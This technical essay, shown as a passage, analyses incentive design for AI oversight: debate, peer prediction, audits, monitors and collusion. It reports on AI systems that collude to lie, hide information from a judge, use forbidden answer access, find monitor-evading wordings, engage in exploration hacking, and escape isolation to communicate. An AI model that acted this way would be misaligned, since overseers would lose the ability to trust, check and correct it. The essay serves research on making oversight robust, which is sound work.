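The determinant is well suited to yes-or-no verdicts on another model's answers, and Chen and colleagues use it for such verdicts in Peer Elicitation Games. One language model generates answers to questions, and three others, the discriminators, each judge whether an answer is correct. Each discriminator's reward is the sum of its determinant payments with each of the other two. After each round, the discriminators adjust their judgments to raise that reward, and the majority verdict becomes the signal for the generator.

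The paper's definition of incentive compatibility requires a Nash equilibrium, since it compares honesty with lying only when the other discriminators are honest. Its first lemma makes the stronger claim that honesty is dominant, whatever the others do. The lemma follows from Kong's proof, so it relies on Kong's assumptions and allows other strategies to tie with honesty. According to the appendix, an agent loses nothing by consistently reversing its answers.

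Chen and colleagues prove that learning converges to a "unique" Nash equilibrium in which the discriminators are honest. This equilibrium cannot be unique among all possible strategies, because answering at random and reversing every answer are also equilibria. The proof assumes that rewards are well-behaved near a truthful policy, and the method keeps each discriminator close to such a policy, for example by starting from a model already trained to be truthful.

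A simple case shows how much depends on the starting point. Suppose two discriminators report their honest verdicts with probabilities h₁ and h₂ and reverse them otherwise. Each earns an amount proportional to

(2h₁ − 1)²(2h₂ − 1)².

Even though honesty is dominant, gradual learning leads a discriminator to full honesty only if it starts above h = 0.5. One that starts at 0.6 earns more by becoming more honest and ends at 1, while one that starts at 0.4 earns more by becoming less honest and ends at 0. At exactly 0.5, the payment gives it no incentive to change in either direction.

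In tests on multiple-choice questions, the system did better than methods that ranked answers by the models' own probabilities or rewarded agreement between a generator and a discriminator. These are the accuracies of the majority vote:

| Benchmark | Best other method | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 18.1% | 22.5% |

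The GPQA result is still below the 25% that guessing among four options would give. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest discriminator improved from 57% to 86%, while the strongest went only from 83% to 85%. Much of the gain therefore came from weaker models catching up with a stronger one. All the discriminators were ordinary models with no instructions to deceive. The tests therefore show that the payment can help models pool what they know when they mostly try to be right, but not how it affects a discriminator that starts out dishonest. By the formula above, the payment would make such a discriminator more consistently dishonest.

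## What happens when the AI systems collude

Dominance and Nash equilibrium both concern a single player that changes its strategy while the others keep theirs. Neither rules out that two players could gain by changing together. A developer who trains several AI systems has to consider joint changes too, because systems that lie together may defeat a protocol even if none of them would gain by lying alone.

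### Joint deviation in an auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy because a bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not the price they would pay. A bidder who values the item at 10 wants to win at any price below 10 and lose at any price above it, and bidding exactly 10 achieves both.

Suppose two bidders value the item at 10 and 8. If both bid truthfully, the first wins, pays 8 and gains 2, while the second gains nothing. If the second stays out, the price falls to 0 (assuming the seller sets no minimum) and the first gains 10. If the first then pays the second 4 for staying out, they gain 6 and 4, and the seller loses 8. The second bidder has no reason to break the deal, since it could win only by bidding above 10 for an item it values at 8.

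Game theorists call a mechanism group strategy-proof if no group of players can make every member better off by misreporting together. Under a stronger definition, no group can make even one member better off without making another worse off. If the bidders cannot pay each other, the auction meets the weaker definition, because only one of them can win. It fails the stronger one, because the second bidder loses nothing by staying out. With side payments, the auction fails both definitions.

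AI systems could make side payments by trading favors across many tasks. They could collude to earn more reward from the protocol by lying together. They could also collude for an outside goal, to get the user to accept a particular answer, and may give up reward to do so. A protocol that prevents collusion for reward can still be vulnerable to collusion for an outside goal.

### Why two debaters cannot both gain reward

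In a zero-sum debate, the two debaters cannot both do better by colluding than by being honest. Suppose the first debater's reward is v when both are honest, so the second's is −v. For both to gain, the first would need an average reward above v and the second an average above −v, but those averages would add up to more than zero. Taking turns to win, choosing the winner at random or paying each other doesn't change this, because their rewards still add up to zero.

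Each debater also gains by breaking a pact, as long as the judge recognizes the truth when one of them tells it. In the contest between two reporters described earlier, a liar scores −1 against an honest system, and two liars score 0 each. If both have agreed to lie, either can score 1 by telling the truth. If they take turns losing by lying, the one due to lose can raise its score from −1 to 0 by being honest. In many repeated games, players keep such agreements to avoid later punishment. But punishment is no threat to a debater whose honest strategy secures the value of the game, because it cannot push the debater's average reward below that value.

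Debate can easily lose the protection against collusion that comes from being zero-sum. Irving and colleagues consider rewarding both debaters when both seem honest. The game would then no longer be zero-sum, and because nobody can define honesty in advance, the debaters could agree on lies that sound consistent. Irving and colleagues also consider a debater that can hack the debate software so that both sides win every time. The other debater could win the current debate by reporting the attempt, but it would get more reward by keeping quiet and winning every later debate.

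*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) deliberately drops the zero-sum rule. It reports that dishonest debaters in competitive debates misrepresented the task's requirements and used an overconfident tone to mislead the judge. In the collaborative version it proposes, debaters fill gaps in each other's arguments and check their own claims for errors, and software verifies that quotations match the source. The underlying theory assumes that each debater benefits when its messages reduce uncertainty about the right answer. Debaters with this aim would have no reason to collude on a lie. In scalable oversight, however, the developer often has no right answer to score them against, and rewarding them for seeming helpful would bring back the problem that Irving and colleagues describe.

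The zero-sum argument also requires exactly two players. If three debaters share a prize of 1 and the majority answer wins, each expects 1/3 when all are honest. Two of them can agree on a false answer and take 1/2 each. An AI judge can act as a third player even in an ordinary debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. It lists the risk that a model standing in for human judges deliberately misrepresents their judgment, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

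### Debaters that care about the answer

Now suppose both reporters in the contest want the overseer to believe a false claim. Each gains w if the overseer believes it, which happens only if neither reporter contradicts it.

| | Second: true | Second: false |
|---|---|---|
| First: true | 0, 0 | +1, −1 |
| First: false | −1, +1 | w, w |

The rewards still sum to zero, but the full payoffs do not. If w is above 1, it is an equilibrium for both systems to lie, because a system that betrays its partner gains 1 and loses w. If w is between 0 and 1, honesty is still strictly dominant in a single contest, although both systems would be better off if both lied.

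Repeated contests can now sustain collusion. Suppose each system lies until the other betrays it, then always tells the truth. Betraying the other system earns 1 once and nothing afterwards, while colluding earns w in every contest. If each contest is equally likely to be the last, collusion holds when the systems expect at least 1/w contests in total, including the current one. With w = 0.1, an expected total of ten contests is enough. The systems must recognize each other, or at least learn from one contest how to behave in the next.

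Debaters may not need an agreement to collude. Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, studies debaters who know which of two answers is correct and speak in turn, each hearing the earlier answers. After enough rounds of evidence, the answer with more debaters behind it wins, and the correct answer wins ties because it is slightly easier to support. A randomly chosen debater on the winning side gets the prize. Every debater also slightly prefers that the human be wrong.

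With two debaters, both tell the truth. The first does not risk lying because the second would win the whole prize by contradicting the lie, and the second does not contradict the truth because it would lose.

With three debaters, all of them lie. If the first two disagree, the third can make either side win and expects half the prize either way, so it lies because it slightly prefers human error. The second debater can predict this. If the first has told the truth, the second expects half the prize by lying and only a third by telling the truth. If the first has lied, the second would lose by telling the truth, because the third would side with the lie. The first debater therefore also does best by lying. Each debater expects a third of the prize, the same as if all three were honest.

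Sornwanee proves that the same pattern holds for larger numbers of debaters, who tell the truth when their number is even and lie when it is odd. The pattern reverses if the debaters slightly prefer the human to be right but the truth is slightly harder to support, so a developer could not safely use it to choose the number of debaters without knowing which case applies. The proof also assumes that every debater reasons perfectly about those who speak later, but it shows that very weak outside preferences can decide the result when the rewards are evenly balanced.

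A debater can sometimes serve an outside goal without saying anything its opponent could expose. In the version of doubly-efficient debate with random human judgments, Alice states a probability at each step, and the judge allows a small error. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that Alice can shift these probabilities slightly to convey information about an unrelated question and still win. The amount she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Her opponent, Bob, gains nothing by challenging an error the judge allows, so the zero-sum reward gives him no reason to stop her. Holland and colleagues propose that Bob also check for errors that persist across several rounds. This check limits the method but makes more work for the judge.

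### Copies that act alike

Two copies of the same model may behave alike without communicating or planning together. In the agreement game, behaving alike is enough to earn them the full reward, even when both make the same mistake.

Similarity also weakens the argument from betrayal. When we say that honesty is dominant in the contest, we compare payoffs within one column of the table, which assumes that the first system's choice is no evidence of the second's. A system that knows its opponent is a copy might expect both to make the same choice. It would then compare only both telling the truth with both lying, and would prefer lying for any w above 0.

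The expected similarity does not have to be perfect. If the system thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability c, honesty has an expected payoff of 1 − c and lying has one of cw − (1 − c). Lying is better when

c > 2/(2 + w).

For w = 0.1, this means a probability above about 95%, and for w = 0.5 it means one above 80%.

It is uncertain whether trained models would reason this way. Reward training discourages collusion, because if one copy tells the truth while the other lies, the honest copy wins and training reinforces its honesty. But training can reinforce honesty only if some copy tries it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying behavior that training would reinforce, as the main way training could miss the intended equilibrium. It calls for evidence that the model has tried the high-reward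 options, and says that nobody yet knows how to get such evidence robustly.

### Lying together in peer prediction

Peer prediction has no zero-sum rule that rewards players for exposing each other. In the reversed-answer equilibria, players who all reverse their reports can earn exactly what they would earn if they were all honest. The mechanism therefore gives a group no reason to prefer the truth, so even a small outside incentive can lead the group to lie.

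Players can even earn more by ignoring the truth if they can all observe something else to report. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) use the example of students who grade each other's essays. Judging quality takes effort, but every student can see an essay's length at a glance. They consider any scheme that pays students based only on their reports and works without knowing how likely each combination of opinions is. The reports don't reveal which feature the teacher wanted the students to judge. If such a scheme can get students to report either quality or length, there are settings in which reporting length pays everyone at least as well and saves them the effort of judging quality. No such scheme can therefore guarantee that the honest equilibrium pays best.

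The log score of Qiu and colleagues has the same weakness when participants share a signal that the expert cannot infer. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and two participants have independent signals about it that are right 80% of the time. If both are honest, each scores 0.066 on average. If both instead report a shared random bit, and the expert has come to expect this, each scores log 2, or 0.69, about ten times as much. The theorem that no equilibrium gives a higher score than the honest one does not cover this case, because in its model a report can depend only on the participant's own answer.

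People find such equilibria without discussion. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran an online experiment in which each player privately received one of two kinds of candy and reported which kind it was. The candy came from a randomly chosen house that gave M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time, so a player's own candy was evidence about what the others had received. Each player's pay depended on how their report compared with the others'. Players could not talk, but they saw a summary of past reports and played 20 or 30 rounds together. The researchers inferred each player's strategy from the pattern of reports.

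| Payment rule | Expected pay if all are honest | Uninformative equilibrium most often reached | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on "M&M's" pays $1.50, on "gummy bears" $1.20 | $0.91 | All say "M&M's" (46% of games) | About 5% |
| Matching on either pays $1.50 | $0.98 | All say "gummy bears" (36%) | Under 4% |
| Four players, and it does not pay for all to say the same | $0.90 | All report nearly at random (11%) | None |
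| Four players, and each gets only $0.15 if all say the same | $0.50 | All say "M&M's" (under 2%) | None |

Under the second rule, players settled on gummy bears because they were slightly more common, at 55% of the candy. The third and fourth rules mostly stopped players from all giving the same report but did not make them honest. People in a comparison group played alone for a flat $0.90 per round, and two thirds reported truthfully throughout.

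The game's instructions made clear that false reports were acceptable, and telling the truth took no effort, so the flat payment worked under favorable conditions. The experiment also used an older payment scheme than those researchers have tried on language models. Still, the experiment shows that repeated feedback can be enough for players to coordinate on worthless reports, and AI systems that learn from such payments get a lot of feedback.

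### When most participants deceive

Qiu and colleagues tested their method with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and told one, two or three of them to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, honest participants scored higher than a single deceiver but lower than the deceivers when there were two or three.

A much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, did better. Honest participants scored higher than deceivers with one or two deceivers, and results were mixed with three. Qiu and colleagues also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned by switching to deception while the others' answers stayed the same. Honesty scored higher overall in this comparison, even with three deceivers.

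The second comparison is the relevant one for a participant deciding whether to deceive, and it suggests that a lone honest participant among deceivers need not lose by staying honest. But Qiu and colleagues' training method uses the first comparison, since it teaches a model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to a question over the lowest-scoring one. With three deceivers, even the small expert could therefore produce the wrong training signal on some questions.

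Neither comparison measures how much the deceivers could gain by planning a shared lie, because they were following instructions to deceive rather than trying to raise their joint score. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems do not cover collusion. They suggest looking for guarantees like those of fault-tolerant computer networks, which keep working when a limited share of machines send false messages.

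### Separating the systems and varying the models

Keeping the systems apart, as multi-prover proofs require, prevents them from adapting their lies during questioning. A developer can also pair debaters at random and hide their identities, which makes a pact based on future contests harder to maintain. But separated systems can still coordinate through habits they learned in the same training, or through features they can all see in a question. Separation can also fail. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report on a hacking incident, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

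Using different base models makes it less likely that the systems share mistakes or can count on each other to make the same choice. But different models can still detect that an essay is long, and they may have trained on much of the same text.

A developer who uses different models to prevent collusion in debate may give one debater an advantage. Irving and colleagues recommend debaters of roughly equal strength, since a much stronger one may tell lies that its opponent cannot refute, and they point out that the easiest way to achieve this is to use copies of one model. Similarity matters even more in prover-estimator debate, because Bob must know whatever Alice knows about her argument. Two models of similar ability from separate developers would be a reasonable compromise, if such a pair is available.

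### Paying systems to expose each other

Larger rewards for exposing a lie make betrayal more attractive. If the winner of the contest gains 10 instead of 1, and the loser loses 10, a pact with w = 0.1 needs an expected 100 contests instead of 10 to hold. The judge must still be able to confirm the lie, and the reward must not encourage false accusations.

Collusion also limits how the developer can fund the reward. In the game between an agent and its helper, giving the helper 5 for a confirmed flaw made the agent lie less often, as long as each system acted alone. But with that reward, the pair earns 5 in total when the helper exposes a false report and only 2 when the report is honest. Two copies that swap roles could earn an average of 2.5 each per task, instead of 1, by planting flaws and reporting them. If the whole reward comes out of the liar's own earnings, as in a zero-sum debate,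 the pair gains nothing by staging exposures.

Bergemann and colleagues develop a different kind of competition, in which each agent's incentive to change its action depends on what the other agent does. They show that if the agents' biases follow a known pattern, the user can get close to the ideal outcome without knowing the biases themselves. The method could keep agents in check when each pursues its own interests, but agents that collude to maximize their total payoff would need a separate analysis.

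### Checking against an outside source

Systems cannot raise their rewards by colluding if each system's reward depends only on whether its own reports match trusted answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose comparing a random share of reports with the assessments of trusted evaluators and giving a fixed reward for all the others. Honesty is then dominant if the checks are frequent enough to make honest work worth the effort.

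This scheme needs no more checks than a scheme that combines checks with peer prediction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove this for all the general-purpose peer-prediction schemes they knew of, under mild conditions, even though they required only that honesty be the best-paying equilibrium in the combined schemes. Paying for agreement also strengthens the dishonest equilibria, so the checks have to overcome that extra incentive.

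In the agreement game with spot checks, for example, the developer had to check more than 20% of the items when the payment for a true report on a checked item was 9 and the gain from each lie was 1. If the developer pays a flat amount for unchecked items instead of paying for matching reports, checking just over 11% is enough.

A few checks can also keep a hierarchy of reporters honest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown describe a scheme by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues in which teachers check only the top layer of student graders, and peer prediction determines the rewards of every lower layer. If the checks on the top layer are strong enough, honesty is the only equilibrium. When each grader's reward depends only on reports from the layer above, the highest member of any colluding group is compared with honest graders and loses by lying. The group therefore cannot make every member better off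 unless the others compensate that member. Recursive reward modeling would have the same protection if each helper's reward depended only on the levels below it, but rewarding an agent for finding flaws in the next agent's work makes the two agents' rewards depend on each other.

When AI systems collude to pursue a goal outside the protocol, external checks work only if the expected penalty for a lie exceeds what the lie is worth to the systems. The checks also need an evaluator that the systems cannot recruit. For questions that people cannot judge, the evaluator may itself have to be an AI system, or the check may have to be a slow and expensive human investigation of a small random sample.

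## What happens when other players do not play the equilibrium

AI systems that never collude may still fail to play the equilibrium that a theorem describes. One may make mistakes, such as overlooking a lie it could have refuted, or it may still be learning, so its behavior keeps changing. Even when every system plays its equilibrium strategy, some branches of the game never occur. If a debater never lies, for example, nobody finds out how its opponent would respond to a lie.

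### Opponents that err or are still learning

Unless honesty is dominant, an opponent's mistakes can make lying the better choice. Suppose a debater wins 70% of the time with an honest answer. With a false answer, it wins 10% of the time if its opponent points out the flaw and 90% of the time if the opponent misses it. Lying is then the better choice against an opponent that misses the flaw more than 75% of the time.

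A poor opponent may also add nothing to what the judge could do alone. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a critic on code and logic tasks in which the judge could see all the relevant information. Debate improved the rewards only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening verdict, and rebuttals made no difference.

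Training reinforces whatever wins at the time, so a debater can learn to lie while its opponent is still learning and making mistakes. It will unlearn the habit only if the opponent improves and the debater then tries honesty again.

### Refutations that nobody uses

Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 to deal with branches of a game that play never reaches. A subgame is the rest of a game from any point where the players know everything that has happened so far. Strategies are subgame-perfect if they form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that never occur.

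Suppose an agent earns 1 for an honest report, 2 for a lie that nobody challenges, and 0 for a lie that a critic refutes. The critic earns 0 if it stays silent and loses 0.5 if it refutes a lie, because the judge penalizes long rebuttals. If the critic's strategy is to refute every lie, the agent does best by being honest, and the critic never has to refute anything. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But the critic's threat is empty, because if the agent did lie, the critic would do better by staying silent. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agent lies and the critic stays silent.

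If the developer gives the critic an extra reward of 1 for each refutation, the threat to refute lies becomes credible, and the agent is honest in the subgame-perfect equilibrium. Refuting lies is then the critic's dominant strategy, but only weakly. As long as the agent is honest, a critic that would refute every lie gets the same reward as one that would ignore them all, so training doesn't favor refuting lies, and the critic can lose the skill. If it would then refute fewer than half of all lies, the agent again gets more reward from lying than from honesty.

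Occasional mistakes by the agent can help by giving the critic practice at catching lies. If the agent lies by accident in one report out of 1,000, the critic gets about 100 chances to practice in 100,000 reports. A developer could also plant lies for the critic to find.

Economists have found that learning does not reliably lead to subgame-perfect play. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a way to divide some money, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the responder accepts any positive offer, so the proposer offers almost nothing. In *Learning to be imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) modeled players who learn with some random error. They argue that responders are likely to make more errors than proposers, and that learning then readily leads to Nash equilibria that are not subgame-perfect. Rejecting a tiny offer costs responders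 very little, so they have little reason to stop. Proposers meanwhile learn to avoid tiny offers, so responders stop getting practice at accepting them.

In that game, an empty threat survives because nobody tests it. The same effect could help an oversight protocol if the critic's threat to refute lies were empty, or harm it if a critic had never learned to refute them. Proving that honesty is subgame-perfect therefore does not show which of these outcomes training will produce.

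### The inspection game

Like the helper in recursive reward modeling, a checker that pays for each search has a reason to stop when it finds no lies. The standard model of this problem is the inspection game. Suppose a reporter gains 1 from a lie that nobody notices and loses 4 if the checker catches it. Each check costs the checker 0.1, and each lie it misses costs it 1. The reporter's payoff comes first in each cell:

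| | Checker checks | Checker does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter is honest | 0, −0.1 | 0, 0 |
| Reporter lies | −4, −0.1 | 1, −1 |

The ideal outcome, in which the reporter is always honest and the checker never checks, is not stable. If the checker never checks, the reporter gains by lying. The checker then does better by checking, which makes honesty better for the reporter. Once the reporter is honest, the checker gains 0.1 by stopping again, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

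In the only equilibrium, both players randomize. If the checker checks a share c of the reports, a lie earns (1 − c) − 4c on average, which equals the honest payoff of 0 when c = 20%. If a share m of the reports are lies, the checker loses m on average by not checking, which equals what it loses by checking when m = 10%. So 10% of reports are lies, the checker checks 20% of reports, and 8% of reports are uncaught lies.

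A harsher penalty does not reduce lying in this equilibrium. If the penalty for a caught lie rises from 4 to 9, the checking rate that makes the reporter indifferent between lying and honesty falls to 10%, while the lying rate stays at 10%. Uncaught lies therefore rise from 8% to 9% of all reports. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the general rule that each player's equilibrium rate depends entirely on the other player's payoffs. To reduce lying, a developer has to change the checker's payoffs. Halving the cost of a check, or doubling the checker's loss from a missed lie, would cut the lying rate to 5%.

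Learning may not reach this equilibrium. If each player gradually adjusts its rate in proportion to what it would gain, and both adjust at the same speed, the two rates circle the equilibrium without getting closer to it. If lying starts at 10% but checking starts at 16% instead of 20%, the lying rate swings between about 1% and 19%.

A checker that can commit to a checking rate does much better. If it always checks 21% of reports, a lie gives the reporter an average payoff of −0.05, so honesty is strictly best. The checker's expected loss is then only 0.021 per report, compared with 0.1 in the mixed equilibrium. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium with the checker as leader, whereas in prover-estimator debate the untrusted prover leads. But once the reporter is honest, a checker that learns from its own rewards can increase its payoff by checking less. The developer therefore has to enforce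 the rate, for example with a program that selects reports at random. The checker must also stay competent, because if it recognized only half of the lies it examined, it would have to check more than 40% of reports to deter lying.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same model to an AI solver and an AI auditor. It also finds a single mixed equilibrium that is generally not stable, and proposes changing the rewards during training to keep the solver honest with little auditing. In the paper's experiment, a solver based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a program or declined to answer, and an auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. A controller repeatedly chose one of eight reward tables based on how well each had worked so far.

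With changing rewards, the share of problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. With two fixed reward tables, it ended at 60.8% and 59.8%. On a separate benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong answers on 57% of problems, compared with 84% for one of the fixed tables, but it also solved fewer problems because it often declined to answer. These results come from one training run per method. The controller also evaluated its reward tables by running the programs on correct tests, which developers don't have for questions that people cannot judge.

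### An audit experiment with a trader and a risk manager

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested whether random audits keep an AI agent honest. One agent based on GPT-4.1 proposed trades, and another acted as a risk manager and approved or rejected them. The trader attached up to four claims that the risk manager could check, such as whether the trade was meant to reduce risk and whether it stayed within the risk limit. The risk manager audited each proposal with a set probability, checking between one and four of the claims.

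With claims, the risk manager approved more than 96% of the borderline trades that followed the rules, at every audit rate. Without claims, it approved about 9% of these trades when it never audited and none when it always did. This difference follows largely from the design, because the risk manager was instructed to reject borderline proposals without claims it could check.

The experiment also varied the trader's incentives. Let V be the trader's gain if the risk manager approves a trade that breaks the rules, and L its loss if an audit exposes a false claim. Under Bańka and Chudziak's formula, if we ignore the small cost of writing the claims, the trader gains nothing on average by lying when the chance of detection is at least V/(V + L). The table compares that threshold with the share of approved trades that broke the rules. The audit rate was always 30%, so the chance of detection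 was at most that.

| Gain from approval (V) | Loss if caught (L) | Detection needed to deter lying | Approved trades that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 0.0% |

Bad approvals were very rare in the first two rows, even though the audits there were too infrequent to make honesty the better choice by Bańka and Chudziak's own formula. Bad approvals also stayed below 1% when the risk manager never audited. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that the audits deterred deception, but more likely the trader did not fully exploit its incentives. It was following a prompt and was not trained on its payoffs, so it had no chance to learn that lying would increase them.

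The same problem affects the finding that checking one random claim is as safe as checking all four. If one of the four claims is false, auditing 30% of the time and checking a single claim gives only a 7.5% chance of catching it. None of the single-claim audits in the experiment found a problem, so the results do not show how an agent behaves once it has learned how unlikely it is to be caught.

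### An equilibrium that covers every branch

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, build subgame perfection into their definition of successful oversight. An agent completes a task and earns a reward based on the part of its work that an evaluator sees. A monitor sees everything the agent did and either describes a deception or reports that there was none. A fixed verifier then scores the monitor's report:

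- +c if it correctly exposes a deception,
- 0 if it correctly reports that there was none,
- −c if it is wrong.

When the monitor exposes a deception, the agent loses reward in proportion to the score.

In a "subgame-perfect oversight equilibrium", the monitor gives the best possible report on everything the agent could do, including what it never does, and the agent does as well as it can against that monitor. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind has such an equilibrium. The agent is honest in all of them if the verifier is perfect, some honest policy is best for the task itself, and the penalty outweighs whatever the agent gains by deceiving. The agent may still be dishonest in other Nash equilibria.

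Unlike the checker in the inspection game, this monitor loses no reward by checking, so an honest agent and a vigilant monitor can be stable together. The definition excludes a monitor that always reports "no deception", but such a monitor earns the same as a vigilant one if the agent is always honest.

For training, Li, Liu and colleagues let the monitor learn faster than the agent, so that it can adapt to each change in the agent's behavior. They prove that this converges under standard assumptions but say that achieving convergence in practice remains an open problem. In one test, agents answered questions with a search tool and also had forbidden access to the correct answers. These are the shares of cases in which they used it:

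| Agent | Monitor that did not learn | Monitor that kept learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.8% | 0.0% |

With another fixed monitor, deception first fell and then rose sharply. Li, Liu and colleagues explain that the agent tried different wordings until one got past the monitor, and training then reinforced that wording. A learning monitor based on a 3-billion-parameter model also kept the Qwen3-8B agent from using the forbidden answers.

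Each of these runs started from an agent that had already learned to deceive, so the monitor had many lies to learn from. This is a sensible way to train the monitor to refute lies, since it gets no practice at this when the agent is honest. A developer may have to repeat the training, because a monitor that then works only with an honest agent could lose the skill.

### Two attempts to train debaters

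Guan and Hou trained both players in prover-estimator debate on questions about passages several thousand words long. Each player started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims by majority vote. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every round of debates to lower its Brier loss on the subclaims. They updated the prover from its rewards after every fifth round, so it had only 20 updates in 100 rounds.

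Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's Brier loss fluctuated throughout, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of its distance from its starting point stayed almost flat. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave each one a probability near 50%.

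Guan and Hou describe this as convergence to degenerate strategies and attribute it to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training. But their measurements fit the simpler explanation that the players learned almost nothing. The theory assumes a prover that can divide a claim sensibly and an estimator with all of the prover's knowledge, and these models were probably too weak for either role. Guan and Hou list small models and shallow debates among their study's limitations.

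Guan and Hou's game is also not zero-sum, unlike the one in the theorems. They trained the estimator to be calibrated against the commercial models' labels instead of rewarding it for the prover's losses. An estimator with low Brier loss is accurate on average but may still be wrong where a prover would look for errors. The results show that a small-scale implementation can fail even when nobody is trying to deceive, but they are weak evidence about the protocol's incentives.

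Kenton and colleagues had better results in a much larger experiment, the Google DeepMind debate training mentioned earlier. To check whether the solver and critic had stopped improving, they matched each one against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. They did this in addition to tracking win rates, which stay level if both players improve at the same pace. The critic improved for about the first 25% of training and the solver for about the first 40%, after which the results were fairly stable. The researchers saw no clear cycles, although comparing versions 5% of the training apart could miss a slow one. They had also cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to make training more stable.

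In preliminary trials, debate with a critic that did not learn worked no better than training without a critic, so training the critic alongside the solver was essential. When the solver was prompted to give wrong answers, training on the debate rewards still eventually raised its accuracy to about the usual peak. With a weaker judge, this happened even when the critic was also prompted to mislead and kept inventing errors.

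Early in training, the critic often conceded when a solution was correct, as it had been instructed to do. By the end it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, so honest concession was not its best strategy.

### What the debate safety case needs from training

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained through debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Even if a theorem showed that the agent is honest on nearly all questions in every approximate equilibrium of the debate game, the developer would still have to show that training has reached such an equilibrium and that the agent stays honest once deployed.

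The theorem assumes a global equilibrium, in which neither debater could gain much from any other policy. If rewards stop rising, that suggests only a local equilibrium, in which small policy changes do not help. The sketch offers weak evidence that training can find a global equilibrium. Fast algorithms exist for Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table, but the sketch acknowledges that a realistic debate may take far longer to solve.

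One proposed test for exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids rewarded behavior, is to freeze the prover and keep training its opponent to beat it. If the prover's reward barely falls, this is evidence against exploration hacking. The test could also reveal refutations that the opponent never learned because it never needed them.

The sketch relies on continued training to keep the agent honest in use. Every answer and action goes through the same kind of debate as before, and the developer retrains the agent at regular intervals. This can correct gradual drift but cannot undo one disastrous act, so the argument covers only settings where a few bad actions cannot do much harm.

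The sketch assumes that any mistake may be as harmful as possible, because an agent might save its lies for cases the debate cannot catch. If 1% of its actions are bad and it takes 1,000 actions in one run, the developer should expect about ten bad ones, so successful sabotage must require clearly more than ten. The agent works in an isolated data center, which the developer resets after every run so that bad actions cannot build on those from earlier runs. The sketch concludes that, even with these precautions, the argument is not strong with current techniques.

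### Are dominant strategies easier to learn?

Li and colleagues, who designed FBS debate, cite no experiment for their claim that dominant strategies are easier to train toward than Stackelberg equilibria.

When honesty is strictly dominant, a learner has the same reason to become honest even while its opponent is still changing. In the contest between two reporters, for example, honesty earns 1 more than lying whatever the other system does. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, by contrast, the follower's best reply can change whenever the leader's strategy does, so the developer has to let the follower catch up after each small change. This is why Li, Liu and colleagues train the monitor faster than the agent, and why Guan and Hou update the estimator five times as often as the prover.

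The argument is weaker for existing protocols. In FBS debate, honesty is only weakly dominant for the prover, and in the earlier example a liar might lose just one debate in 64. Training would need about 190 debates for a 95% chance of including at least one such loss, so the training signal against lying could be very weak. Dominance also does not guarantee that a player will learn to be honest. In Peer Elicitation Games, a discriminator that starts out mostly dishonest becomes more dishonest as it learns.

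The main practical advantage of FBS debate may be that a fixed program can play the second side, so only the prover has to learn. The fixed monitors and critics that did badly in the experiments were language models with weaknesses that an agent could discover and exploit. The program's sampling rule, by contrast, has a known minimum chance of exposing a false answer however the prover adapts. Random checks at a fixed rate in the inspection game work for the same reason.

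None of these experiments trained models on FBS debate or compared dominant and Stackelberg protocols on the same task. The claim is plausible for games in which honesty wins by a clear margin against every opponent. A fair test of FBS debate would have to measure whether the prover learns to be honest when a single lie rarely makes it lose the debate.

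## What happens when the judge makes mistakes

An oversight protocol rewards whatever the judge accepts, so a proof that honesty is dominant holds only for the kind of judge it assumes. The contest between two reporters had a judge who always recognized the honest report. Suppose instead that when the reports conflict, the judge picks the honest one with probability p. The winner still scores +1 and the loser −1, so the expected rewards are:

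| | Second: true | Second: false |
|---|---|---|
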